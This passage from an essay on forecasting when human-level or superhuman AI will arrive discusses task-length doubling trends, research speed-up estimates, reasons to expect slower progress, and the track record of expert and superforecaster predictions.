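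In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown. He complains that forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their internal work was going. METR's report adds independent support if it mostly confirmed what the companies had said, but if outsiders can't see the evidence, a three-year shift in Lifland's median depends on a lot of trust.

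### What replaced brain estimates

Like Cotra's model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates how much training compute transformative AI would need, but it uses scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the default inputs give a median of 2036 and a 70 per cent chance by 2050. Those inputs extrapolate past trends and don't represent the considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

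Task length is now the best-known measure. METR usually reports the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a system can complete half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later, managed at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length. The increase amounts to about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about three months since 2024 and six and a half months since 2019.

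A forecaster can turn this into a date in the same way as a brain estimate:

months to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / present task length)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. AI would reach tasks of that length in spring 2027 if the length doubles every four months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. Tasks that take six months of work are about six doublings away, which gives early 2028 or autumn 2029. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds another 9 to 17 months, because Mythos Preview managed tasks of only 3 hours and 6 minutes at the higher rate, a fifth of its length at 50 per cent. These choices shift the date by months or a few years, provided the trend continues and software tasks represent other work.

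Benchmarks share that second weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), trends suggest that AI could reach research-level performance across specialised scientific fields within a few years, but experts disagree about the extent and timing. Some abilities can also appear abruptly while average scores rise steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Revenue is a useful independent check, because customers pay only for work they value. Alexander observes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal-computer companies at the same stage.

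The newest input is the speed of research itself. METR's central estimate was a twofold speed-up, of which it guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which fits taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not be surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for that range. Lifland and colleagues note that 1.7 is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. That lead would probably disappear at the low end of METR's range.

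They then extrapolate in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027. The last two methods don't account for further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late, but staff may also overrate their own gains.

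Lifland and colleagues' most elaborate method reuses the forecasting model they had published in August. They keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and in half of those the researcher arrives by February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes that date later. The method is reasonable in principle, but even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 per cent chance, so the forecast uses only a few simulations and relies heavily on a model that has just predicted poorly. Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why the model went wrong, and they warned that their hurried post might contain errors.

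None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computing power, so raising that estimate a thousandfold would not change the date given by the task-length trend. AI Impacts had earlier projected when hardware would match the brain at human cost, and allowed that such hardware might already exist. If hardware mattered far more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as that hardware. AI Impacts therefore took the absence of human-level AI as some evidence that hardware is less important than that.

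### Reasons for expecting a slower path

Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2045, and he offers several reasons it might come later than his median. The top of the human range could be much harder for AI to reach than the bottom, because fewer people work at that level and they produce less training data. AI may also need a kind of continual learning from experience that writing notes to itself can't replace. He expects computing power to become scarce in about 2028, which would also slow progress in algorithms if that progress depends on computing power more than he thinks. Ord predicts slower growth in computing power, which raises the same concern.

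Alexander thinks AI can already answer questions that take more intelligence than most office work, and that its main limits are confusion, poor initiative and invented facts. But these problems might be hiding other limits, so the apparent intelligence of present systems doesn't settle the question of timing. For example, nobody can check whether an AI would manage a department well over three years while it still loses track of the job in the first week.

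Another reason is that present methods may lack something essential. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In the poll, 52.4 per cent thought that AGI would take a fundamental discovery, while 19.4 per cent considered present methods sufficient. Yet 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. At least 18 per cent of the researchers must therefore think both that AGI takes a fundamental discovery and that it already exists or will within five years. The poll is small, but it suggests that researchers who think a breakthrough is needed don't necessarily expect a long wait.

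Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers' predictions converged on a path in which AI goes from assistant to autonomous developer, but diverged after that point. Alexander says that nobody, himself included, knows how progress behaves when there is far more research talent than computing power to test ideas. He thinks the feedback could die out or become extremely fast.

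Outsiders also have reason to suspend judgement. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needs more and better evidence, although she thinks a naive reading of some of the data suggests extreme superintelligence within a year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about future AI results. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this result a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

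The institute's current panel had a similar experience in spring 2026, when it forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. AI had covered most of a predicted eight-month gain in under three weeks, although METR had tested the model earlier.

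The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would mean a doubling time of well over two years, after a year in which they expected a doubling about every seven months. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have checked one answer against the other.

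*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. These experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, so they should probably move their forecasts somewhat towards the companies' earlier dates. How far is unclear, because reaching a benchmark score is different from reaching AGI, and the companies' staff have money and reputation at stake in the answer.

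The experts also disagree a great deal, which the medians don't show. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or less. OpenAI has since made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. If mathematicians accept that the claim settles the problem, even the most confident quarter will have been too cautious about the date.

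Over longer periods, the cautious forecasters have done better. Most of the computer scientists Michie surveyed were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, while Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference had hoped that ten people could make significant advances in one summer. Those bold forecasts were about general ability, while the recent cautious forecasts that failed were mostly about particular tests. Nobody can yet score a modern forecast of AGI, so the recent failures show that experts underestimate how fast AI masters a well-defined task, but they don't show how long the remaining tasks will take.
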